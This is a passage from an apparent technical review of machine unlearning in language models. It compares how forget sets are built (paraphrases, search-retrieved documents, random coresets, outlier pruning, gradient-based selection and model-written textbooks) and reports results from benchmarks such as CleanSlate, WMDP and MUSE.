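*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compared different forms of forget data while keeping the method fixed, and found that the best form depended on the method. Plain text written by GPT-4o gave the best balance overall. Gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) did best when the forget data and the tests were all multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answer. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget text was on the same subject as the tested facts but didn't necessarily state them.

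The cleanest recent comparison holds the facts and the method constant. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote eight questions for each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason supports an assertion. They kept the questions the model could answer and split them into two forget sets that cover the same claims with different question types. Training on one set should then lower the score on the other.

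Forgetting mostly did not transfer from the trained questions to the other set. With gradient difference on computer science claims, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the trained questions, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set. On medical claims, the falls were 43 and 5 percentage points. Llama3-8B was an exception under NPO with a retain loss. After training on one set of questions about retracted papers, its accuracy on the other set dropped from 76.2% to 12.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 64.8 to 51.1, so some of the apparent transfer may be general damage.

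Using only one wording of each fact in the forget set is risky. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), a Llama2-7B model that had unlearned facts about fictitious writers still gave reworded versions of the answers a probability of up to 17.5%. An obvious response is to add paraphrases, which are also the easiest part of Xu and colleagues' ideal forget set for a company to produce. Singh and colleagues trained on five paraphrases of each of 100 questions about minor historical events. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed all 15 new paraphrases, both alone and with unrelated question-answer pairs placed in front.

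By this measure, the original Llama-3.2-3B model contained 76% of the facts. SimNPO left 32%, RMU 12% and NPO 6%. Gradient ascent left none but made the model unusable. JensUn, proposed by Singh and colleagues, also left none and kept the model's general answers nearly as good as before. It trains the model to reply "No idea", using a bounded loss that starts gently. Five wordings were therefore enough for JensUn but clearly not for SimNPO. The tests were all questions, so they give little evidence of whether the forgetting would carry over to other forms of text.

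### How the model first learned the fact

The model learned about Ruth from text other than the forget data the company chooses, and its earlier training can affect the result of unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a test that used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B less likely to produce one wording of an unsafe answer. Whether another wording also became less likely depended on the order of the model's earlier training.

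Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, studied this history directly. They taught models the same invented facts in three ways:

- one sentence per fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father";
- three paraphrases per fact;
- three paraphrased chunks per person, each covering everything about that person in running prose.

The forget set consisted of the exact training text, one new description of each fact, or several new paraphrases of each fact. For models trained on chunks, the exact text was the whole chunk, including facts to be kept. The main dataset had 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, and 100 randomly chosen facts were to be forgotten. A smaller experiment used questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and all 40 facts about two of them were to be forgotten. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and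 task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

Longer or stronger unlearning removes more of the target and more of everything else. Wu and colleagues therefore saved the model at many strengths and summarised the whole trade-off with a measure called Norm-AUC. Let u be the model's average score on the target facts and r its average score on the facts to keep, each divided by its value before unlearning. Plotting r against u gives a curve, and Norm-AUC is the area under it:

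$$\text{Norm-AUC}=\int_0^1 r(u)\,du$$

If both scores fall at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. Perfect selective forgetting would give an area of 1. If the target score has halved by the time the retained score has lost a tenth, a curve drawn in straight lines from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.9) to (0, 0) has an area of 0.70.

The table shows their results on the 862 facts, averaged over three models and both update methods. The tests used wordings that appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the forget set.

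| How the model learned the facts | Forget set: exact text | One new description | Several new paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Three paraphrases per fact | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chunks about a person | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the model had learned each fact from one sentence, a forget set of several new paraphrases worked better than the exact training text in all six combinations of model and method. This is useful to a company that cannot find the original documents. The advantage nearly disappeared when the model had learned each fact from three paraphrases, perhaps because the exact text then also contained several wordings.

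Wu and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first two rows. Across both datasets, learning from paraphrases led to equal or better unlearning in 44 of 48 comparisons, but this count makes the effect look larger than it is. Half of the comparisons use an unnormalised version of the measure, which favours models that knew the facts better at the start, as the models trained on paraphrases did. On Norm-AUC itself, the average gain was about 0.03.

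Chunks have a larger effect. Norm-AUC was around 0.5, meaning that unlearning removed the retained facts about as fast as the targets. Weaker initial knowledge doesn't explain this, since these models began with about the same test scores as those trained on single sentences. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was mixing targets and retained facts in the same chunk, and ran two further experiments. In one, they unlearned everything about 12 people instead of 100 scattered facts, so that each chunk contained only targets or only retained facts, and Norm-AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.13. In the other, they kept the scattered targets but rewrote each chunk as a series of one-fact sentences, and Norm-AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.14.

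Real articles about Ruth are likely to resemble the running prose. If the model learned her employer and her chess title from the same paragraphs, removing only the employer may be harder than removing every fact about her. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers paraphrase training data and separate facts that people may later want removed. This requires guessing removal requests in advance and doesn't help with models that are already trained. They tested only facts that the models learned by fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

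### Masked, rewritten and watermarked forget data

Forget data may also be incomplete or altered. A rights holder might supply only fragments, or a company might have a language model rewrite documents it doesn't want to store. Wang and colleagues simulated such data in three ways. They masked a random 30% of the tokens, had the target model paraphrase each passage, or had it paraphrase with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that identifies machine-written text. They tested two watermarking systems, KGW and SynthID. The main experiment used RMU on biosecurity text from WMDP with the Zephyr-7B model.

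| Forget data | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% |

Damaging the forget data made almost no difference. NPO on the Harry Potter books gave a similar result for forgetting, though rewriting lowered the retained score from 57.2 to 50.7. However, unlearning became noticeably weaker once masking exceeded about 30%, and a KGW watermark strong enough to garble the text left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 37.6%.

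Wang and colleagues also compared which questions each unlearned model got wrong. For every kind of damage, the errors overlapped by more than 93% with those of the model trained on the original text. They attribute this to a few important tokens that cause most of the unlearning. A language model judge marked the tokens that mattered most for biosecurity, and in the examples they report, 89% of these remained after masking and 94.5% after rewriting. Training on the marked tokens alone worked about as well as training on the full text. They conclude that unlearning depends more on the text's underlying meaning than on its surface wording.

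The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion. A rewrite that keeps 94.5% of the important words changes little that a purely word-based method would depend on, so the result fits either explanation. The overlap is also less striking than it looks, because two models that each got 68% of the questions wrong at random would already share 68% of their errors, and two damaged models that both favoured the same answer letter would share more.

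The result is also consistent with the failures that Ye and Paul found. Wang and colleagues varied the wording of the training passages but kept them as passages, and always tested with the same questions, so they did not test whether the forgetting would survive a new form of question. Their forget sets also covered a whole domain or a series of novels, where a word masked in one passage probably appears in many others. Ruth's employer, however, might appear in only one sentence. If the hospital's name were a single token, masking 30% of tokens at random would have a 30% chance of removing the fact from the forget set.

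## Finding and selecting training documents for a deletion request

Suppose a music publisher asks a company to stop its model from reproducing the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The publisher can send the lyrics, but it can't identify which documents, in a training corpus of trillions of tokens, the model learned them from. CleanSlate, a benchmark from Jha and colleagues, tests how well a company could turn such a request into a forget set. It covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025, and 50 books. The unlearning target is a model that no longer recites the requested works, but retains knowledge of what they are about and recites other works as well as before.

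### When a passage counts as extractable

CleanSlate moves along the lyrics ten characters at a time. At each step it takes a window of a 100-character prefix and the 100-character suffix that follows, and multiplies the model's probabilities for the suffix's tokens to get the probability of the exact suffix. The window is *extractable* if this probability is at least 0.001. At that threshold, someone who sampled the continuation 1,000 times would expect to see the exact text about once. This is stricter than it looks, because a 100-character suffix has roughly 25 tokens, so the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.76 on average.

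In CleanSlate, a work qualifies for a deletion request only if at least 5% of its windows are extractable from the model under test. In songs, choruses usually pass the threshold, but verses often don't. Each request names 50 qualifying works. For Llama-3.1-8B, these works contained 599 extractable windows, and the rest of the benchmark contained 11,130. Ideal unlearning would make all 599 unextractable without changing the number in the rest of the benchmark. CleanSlate also includes six tests of general ability and 12,088 questions about the content of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

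### The corpus footprint

The lyrics of a well-known song appear in many places besides lyrics sites. Jha and colleagues use the term *corpus footprint* for all the documents and passages that may support a model's continuation of a work. They get a lower bound on this footprint by measuring coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside an exact match of at least n words in the corpus.

In a 10-billion-token collection prepared for the OLMo 3 models, matches of at least five words cover 94.2% of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of at least 25 words cover 56.4%. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Across the corpora that Jha and colleagues searched, the lyrics appear in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, filler text in a programming answer, and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A company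 that removed only the lyrics pages would miss most of this text.

A footprint can form quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already covers all of its lyrics in matches of 50 words or more. Part of a footprint can be older than the song. A collection that predates "Red Terror" by The Weeknd covers about 20% of its lyrics in matches of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If the company trains against those lines, it also trains against the poem.

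Sometimes the training data contains no document to find. The Weeknd's "Drive" was released after Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-32B were trained, yet both models assign high probabilities to parts of its chorus. The chorus is repetitive, so the prefix given to the models already contains nearly the same words as the suffix they are predicting.

### Forget sets from a search engine

Jha and colleagues use the term *curator* for a procedure that turns a request into a forget set. Two of their curators use BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours passages sharing many words with the query, especially rare words. Both split their corpus into passages of up to 2,000 characters and keep the 100 best matches for each work. One searches the 10-billion-token collection, and the other about 11% of OLMo 3's pretraining data.

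A third curator uses Infini-gram, a tool for finding exact copies. Starting from each character of the lyrics, it finds the longest stretch of at least 20 characters that also occurs in the corpus. It keeps the 100 longest stretches and the text around them. All three search-based curators then cut the text they find into windows of the same shape as the test windows, up to 128 for each work.

The last curator trains on every window of the requested lyrics instead of searching for documents, and these are also the test windows. Jha and colleagues call it evaluation-aware and use it to check whether direct training on the target can change the models at all. A company that has the lyrics could also train on them directly, although it wouldn't normally test on the same windows.

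The table gives averages over six models, all unlearned with SimNPO. The first two columns of figures show how far the number of extractable windows fell. The others show changes in percentage points.

| Curator | Requested works | Other works | Questions about content | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, smaller collection | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
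| Infini-gram, smaller collection | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, the search-based forget sets suppressed about a fifth of the target windows and a slightly larger share of the windows that should have survived. Results varied widely between models. OLMo-3-32B lost 43% to 45% of its target windows and 31% to 36% of the others. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of the others but at most 29% of the targets. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B barely changed. Both corpora come from OLMo's training data, so they are only proxies for the training text of the other four models. This can't fully explain the weak results, since OLMo-3-7B also barely changed.

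The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more updates when the number of passes is fixed. For OLMo-3-32B, the evaluation-aware set had 67,323 windows and the Infini-gram set had 6,187. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was much smaller, at 8,513 and 5,787 windows, but suppression still rose from 19.4% with the Infini-gram set to 100% with the evaluation-aware set. Size is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference in suppression.

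Training on the exact lyrics also suppressed most of what the models could recite from other works. Jha and colleagues attribute this to passages that appear in more than one work. The retain set may also be responsible. It always consisted of 1,646 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the objective did little to prevent a general loss of recitation. The study didn't test a retain set made of other songs and books.

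### One forget set with three update methods

The weak results for search depend heavily on the update method, SimNPO. Jha and colleagues also ran two other update methods on the same forget sets for three of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B).

| Forget set | Update method | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
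| BM25, pretraining sample | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining sample | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The 32.8% for RMU is the average of a 97.0% fall on Llama-3.1-8B and almost no change on the other two models. The Llama model's score on school mathematics problems also dropped from 50.6% to about 2%, so it stopped reciting lyrics largely because its general abilities had been destroyed. Some of the gap between SimNPO and UNDIAL may come from their settings. SimNPO made one pass over the data and gave the forget loss an eighth of the weight of the retain loss, while UNDIAL made two passes with equal weights.

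Results for a forget set depend on the update method, so testing with only one method can be misleading. With SimNPO, the BM25 set achieves 10.5% suppression and the lyrics themselves achieve 100%, but with UNDIAL, the BM25 set does almost as well as the lyrics. Comparisons between update methods also depend on the forget set. SimNPO and UNDIAL tie on suppression with the evaluation-aware set, but UNDIAL is almost 88 percentage points higher with the BM25 set. A ranking of methods on one forget set may therefore not hold for another, and a developer who plans to build forget sets by search needs a comparison that uses such sets. On average, no combination of forget set and update method suppressed the requested works without also suppressing many others.

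### Matching text need not be the cause

A search finds text that resembles the lyrics, but it doesn't show that the model learned the lyrics from that text. Jha and colleagues found that the most extractable passages often have the most matches in the corpus, but they treat this as a diagnostic, not proof of cause. A direct test is to remove the matching text and retrain the model.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) worked with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed 151,598 sequences this way. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and trained a new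 model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a recorded sequence. This cut the figure to about 1% but removed 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

Near-duplicates and predictable patterns explain the surviving sequences. Liu and colleagues looked up a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates for all of them. Many were templates, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname on each page. After the strictest filter, the remaining sequences were mainly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, also reports that many of the memorised sequences are software licences and other boilerplate.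 Document openings contain a lot of such text, so the 40% figure may not apply to song lyrics.

Liu and colleagues also taught models to recite texts by training them on damaged copies. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. A model with only half a billion parameters learned to recite the original. A search for exact phrases longer than a few words would have found none of these copies.

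Text overlap can therefore mislead a company about which documents affected the model. The restaurant review matches the chorus but may have had no effect, while the model may have learned a good deal from a garbled transcription with no long match. Even retraining from scratch without the matching documents might not satisfy the publisher. Influence estimation comes closer to identifying the documents responsible because it tries to measure how much each training example contributes to an output, but Jha and colleagues describe its use on trillion-token corpora as an open challenge. A company can also avoid the search by having a language model write the forget set.

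### Small random subsets

Once a company has collected relevant text, it may not need to use all of it. A *coreset* is a subset that gives about the same result as the full dataset. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that a random 5% of the forget set is often enough. The table shows their results for biosecurity knowledge on the Zephyr-7B model. Each cell gives accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

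| Forget set | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% / 58.5% | 64.7% / 58.5% |
| All 600 articles | 30.5% / 57.5% | 25.9% / 52.2% |
| Random 60 articles | 27.6% / 56.7% | 25.5% / 50.7% |
| Random 30 articles | 28.0% / 56.7% | 27.5% / 54.1% |

The small sets reduce the amount of data needed but not the amount of training. RMU made one pass over the 600 articles and 20 passes over the 30, so the model processed about the same number of articles in both cases. With only six articles, RMU needed more than 70 passes to reach a similar result.

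Pal and colleagues also tried three deliberate rules for selecting articles. One selected the articles that produced the largest gradients during unlearning, another those at a typical distance from the centre of a cluster of similar articles, and the third those the model seemed to have memorised best. None was reliably better than choosing at random.

The effect was less consistent on the two MUSE collections. After RMU on the Harry Potter books, the model retained more knowledge with 5% of the data than with all of it, scoring 54.6 against 40.3. On the news articles, however, RMU worked much better with some random 5% subsets than with others. The factual score averaged 13 across five trials, with a standard deviation of 17.

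Unlearning with a subset may also be easier to undo. Pal and colleagues used NPO to unlearn biosecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated mathematics problems. The models unlearned on small subsets sometimes regained the knowledge faster and more fully. However, an attack that searches for adversarial prompts recovered about as much from a model unlearned on 30 articles as from one unlearned on 600.

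### Deleting a subset before retraining

A small subset is much less useful if the company plans to delete it and retrain, because the rest of the data keeps teaching the model. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask how few examples of an unwanted kind a developer can delete and still remove that kind's influence. Let p₁ be the distribution of unwanted data, p₂ the distribution of data to keep, and p the distribution after editing. They require

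$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures here how badly p predicts data from another distribution. The edited data should predict unwanted examples badly and wanted examples well. When the distributions are bell curves of equal width, the smallest possible ε for a given α is

$$\varepsilon=\big(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)}\big)^2 \qquad\text{for } \alpha\ge \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$$

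If the divergence between unwanted and wanted data is 2, a developer can reach α = 2 without moving away from the wanted data (ε = 0) by keeping only the wanted distribution. Reaching α = 4.5 would require moving away from the wanted data by ε = 0.5.

Their basic selection rule is to delete the unwanted examples that lie farthest from the average wanted example. For text, the best variant also prioritises examples close to the unwanted average, so it removes the most typical unwanted text first. The table shows how much of the unwanted data each approach had to delete to halve the measure of its influence.

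| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, similar to the wanted data | 65% | 18% |
| Artificial data, very different from the wanted data | 65% | 50% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam messages | 90% | 75% |
| Pictures of cats | 80% | 50% |

Selection helps, but on the real datasets half or more of the unwanted data still had to be deleted. The models were small classifiers, retrained after each deletion, so the percentages may not apply to language models. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), which continues this line of work, makes the same general point that deleting a small random subset often has little effect.

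This is consistent with the coreset effect. Pal and colleagues trained the model to unlearn biosecurity using only 30 of the 600 articles. If a developer instead deleted 30 articles and retrained, the model would still learn biosecurity from the other 570.

### Pruning outliers

*UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that unlearning does more harm when the forget examples are widely spread in the model's internal representations, so its method removes outliers from the forget set first. It records the model's activations at the last token of each forget question, then splits the set repeatedly at random points with an algorithm called an isolation forest. Questions that end up alone after few splits count as outliers. The method drops the most isolated 10% and unlearns the rest.

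Patil and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on six topics from a collection of short factual prompts. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 after ten passes of gradient ascent. The neighbouring questions cover related facts outside the forget set, and the utility score combines several measures of retained knowledge.

| Forget set | Forget questions | Neighbouring questions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
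| None | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Full set | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

UPCORE nearly doubled the utility score compared with using the full set, and forgetting was equally thorough. But most of the knowledge tested by neighbouring questions was still lost.

The model also forgot the questions that UPCORE had left out. With gradient ascent, its score on them fell from 1.00 to 0.053. When Patil and colleagues left out a random 10% instead, the score on the omitted questions fell to 0.022, so this forgetting doesn't depend on UPCORE's rule for choosing which questions to omit.

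### Starting from an unwanted output

Some requests begin with a bad answer from the model and no pool of relevant documents. RASLIK (randomized antipodal search on linearized influence kernel), from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, uses the answer itself as the query. For an unwanted output y and a training example x, it compares the gradients of the model's loss ℓ:

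$$\rho(y,x)=\cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(y;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x;\theta)\big)$$

A value near 1 means that training on x changes the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on y, so x goes into the forget set. Examples with strongly negative values go into the retain set, because training on them should make y less likely. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so RASLIK compresses each one into a short list of random projections. It can search for retain examples with no extra computation by reversing the signs of the compressed query. It still has to compute a gradient once for every training example, which would take a lot of computation for a pretraining corpus.

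The main experiments used two models that had learned the unwanted behaviour through fine-tuning on one of two datasets. One dataset used 5,000 examples to teach the model to answer with science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!". The other mixed 2,000 examples about an invented world with 20,000 ordinary instructions. Testing each model and dataset with two forms of gradient ascent gave eight comparisons.

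The paper reports that RASLIK consistently outperformed the other selection methods, including an "oracle" that drew forget examples from the labelled unwanted data. That conclusion rests largely on a combined distance score. On the separate scores, RASLIK led to both more forgetting and more retention than BM25 in five of the eight comparisons, but it beat the oracle on both in only one. In these tests, gradients therefore seem somewhat better than shared words for selecting forget examples, but the evidence that they improve on correct labels is weak.

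### Efficient unlearning or easy benchmarks

A few examples might be enough because unlearning generalises well from them, or because almost any damage to the model in the target area can pass the benchmarks.

Pal and colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation for the coreset effect. A random 5% of the biosecurity articles contains about 14% of the relevant keywords in the full set, and training on keywords alone produced most of the forgetting. They expect the effect to shrink if the forget examples are independent of one another. A small subset would then be reasonable for a repetitive domain but poor for a list of unrelated facts. In tests on scientific claims by Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, forgetting often did not extend even to new questions about the same claim.

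The unlearned models' behaviour suggests that the tests are also easy. In the examples Pal and colleagues print, their models continued biology passages with gibberish, whether trained on the full set or on 5% of it. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish a model that has lost hazardous facts from one that breaks down on biological vocabulary, and 30 articles may be enough to cause the breakdown.

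In another experiment, Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced three quarters of the oracle's forget set with unrelated examples. With one form of gradient ascent, the model scored 0.081 on the unwanted behaviour, compared with 0.084 after unlearning with the clean set. The scores on ordinary prompts were only 0.133 and 0.147, so general damage to the model may account for much of the forgetting in both cases.

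A fair test of efficient unlearning would compare target items left out of the forget set with similar items that the model should keep. UPCORE comes closest to this test. After gradient ascent, the model kept about 5% of its original score on the omitted targets and 23% on neighbouring questions, so it forgot the targets more thoroughly but also lost most of its score on the neighbours.

The evidence so far suggests that easy benchmarks explain unlearning results better than precise generalisation does, at least for broad targets. In a domain test, forgetting that spreads beyond the training examples counts as success if general scores hold up, but in CleanSlate it counts as damage when it reaches songs that nobody asked to remove. If the publisher asked for 50 songs to be removed and the company ran unlearning on only three, many of the other 47 might well become harder to extract, but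 so might other publishers' songs.

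## Synthetic forget sets written from the name of a domain

A developer who wants a model to forget biosecurity may have neither the training documents nor an expert to choose substitutes. A language model can write the forget set instead, in the simplest case from the word "biosecurity" alone. Zhu and colleagues use an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, to write it, while Xu and colleagues use the model that will undergo unlearning.

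### A textbook on the subject to be forgotten

Zhu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o-mini to act as a scholar with over 20 years' experience and plan a textbook. The model first names ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points for each of four levels of reader (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which gives 800 points in total. It then writes five chapters on each point, or 4,000 in all. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

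The outline is meant to make the text more varied, but it also leads to some text that has little to do with danger. One printed sample from the biosecurity set explains the role of tea in the health customs of many Asian cultures.

To compare forget sets, Zhu and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in one utility score:

$$U=-\tfrac12 S_f+\tfrac12 S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on a test of the target domain. S_r is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability: MMLU, the trivia questions of TriviaQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. When they unlearned biosecurity from Mistral-7B with RMU, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, a drop of 54.2%, both with the WMDP experts' data and with the textbook. General ability fell by 5.2% with the experts' data and by 9.4% with the textbook:

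$$U_{\text{expert}}=27.1-2.6=24.5\qquad U_{\text{textbook}}=27.1-4.7=22.4$$

The MMLU scores printed for these two runs imply smaller losses of about 3.2% and 3.6%, which would make the two sets almost equal.

Since guessing scores 25%, a model that forgot the whole domain and lost nothing else would have a utility of about 31 here. On cybersecurity, Mistral starts at 41.5%, so the same result would give a utility of about 20. Utilities can therefore be compared within a row of the table below but not between domains. RR (representation rerouting) trains the model's activations on forget text to point in a different direction from the original ones.

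| Domain, model and method | Experts (WMDP) | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword | Contest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 13.7 | – |
| Biosecurity, Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 19.2 | – |
| Biosecurity, Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 8.4 | – |
| Biosecurity, Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Biosecurity, Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 2.8 | – |
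| Biosecurity, Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 | – |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, RMU | 19.7 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 22.1 | −1.4 |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, RR | 2.0 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 18.7 | 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, ELM | 13.9 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3, RMU | 18.1 | 17.3 | −6.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3, RR | 22.9 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3, ELM | 13.5 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.0 |

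The keyword sets consist of 20,000 short facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote without an outline. The filtered sets are existing texts on "Biology" and "Computer Science", which are much broader subjects than the ones to be forgotten, so the comparison does not show what careful filtering could achieve. The textbook beat both alternatives in eight of the 12 rows.

Expert data still worked better for biosecurity, with an average utility of 22.5 against 17.8. The largest gap was on Llama 3 with RMU, where expert data lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%. The textbook lowered it only to 49.2%, leaving about half of the model's advantage over guessing. For cybersecurity, the textbook has the higher average (17.3 against 15.0), but only because of the row for Mistral with RR. Without that row, expert data leads by 17.6 to 16.8.

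With the expert set in that row, Mistral's score on the mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 3.7%. The contest reports did similar damage more often. These are players' accounts of how they solved puzzles in hacking competitions, scraped from the website CTFtime, and Zhu and colleagues class them as an expert-curated set too. After RMU with these reports, Mistral solved 4.5% of the mathematics problems, and Llama 3's score fell from 75.3% to 1.8%. The WMDP cybersecurity texts come from the code-sharing site GitHub, so both sets probably contain a lot of code and step-by-step working. The retain set, WikiText, contains little of either, which may explain why the mathematics scores fell.

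The pipeline needs only the name of a domain, but its evaluation also needed a way to choose settings. For each combination, Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and averaged the results of the three with the highest utility. A developer who has only the name has no test of the domain for making that choice.

### Why a textbook could beat the novels themselves

Zhu and colleagues compared two forget sets for Harry Potter, a textbook about the wizarding world and excerpts from the novels. The textbook gave higher utility in all six combinations of model and method. On Llama 3 with RMU, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the series fell from 75.6% to 26.2% with the textbook and to 36.8% with the excerpts. The mathematics score stayed at 73.3% with the textbook but dropped to 20.6% with the excerpts.

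Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the outline but don't test a mechanism. The kind of text is a likely explanation. The questions test factual knowledge, which a textbook states directly, while a page of a novel is mostly dialogue and action. With excerpts, much of RMU's disruption therefore falls on ordinary narrative English, which WikiText doesn't protect because it contains no fiction.

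The textbook form alone isn't enough, however. When GPT-4o-mini wrote chapters without the outline, utility on Llama 3 with RR was 21.3, compared with 29.4 for the excerpts and 33.4 for the full textbook.

A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether the model still recites the books, which may be what a copyright holder cares about most. Xu and colleagues tested this on the MUSE model fine-tuned on the novels, using gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The recitation score fell from 99.8 to 11.2 after unlearning with the novels and to 11.8 with a textbook, so text that only described the books suppressed recitation almost as well as the books themselves. But the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 66.9 to 12.0 with the novels and 9.2 with the textbook, so general damage probably explains much of the suppression.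 The textbook was slightly more harmful than the novels here, the reverse of the result on Llama 3.

### Does diversity help?

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the outline and measured the variety of the resulting text with Self-BLEU. This scores how much each text shares short word sequences with the others, so a higher score means less variety. Each cell gives Self-BLEU followed by the average utility over both models and all three methods.

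| Outline | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 / 17.8 | 0.811 / 17.3 | 0.778 / 28.1 |
| No points | 0.880 / 13.5 | 0.880 / 17.4 | – |
| No points or reader levels | 0.899 / 12.7 | 0.903 / 17.8 | – |
| None | 0.930 / 14.2 | 0.930 / 16.9 | 0.913 / 21.7 |

Every step of the outline makes the text more varied, but more varied text doesn't always improve unlearning. In cybersecurity, the added variety has almost no effect, and in biosecurity its benefit depends on the method. With RR on Llama 3, utility was 21.4 with the full outline and 5.0 with none. With RMU, the set written without an outline did better on both models, scoring 26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3. RMU may need only a strong, repeated signal from the domain's vocabulary, which would fit Pal and colleagues' finding that keywords alone produced most of the forgetting.

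### BiForget

BiForget, Xu and colleagues' framework, has the target model write about what it knows. It relies little on stronger models; GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates once, in advance. For a domain, BiForget works in two stages.

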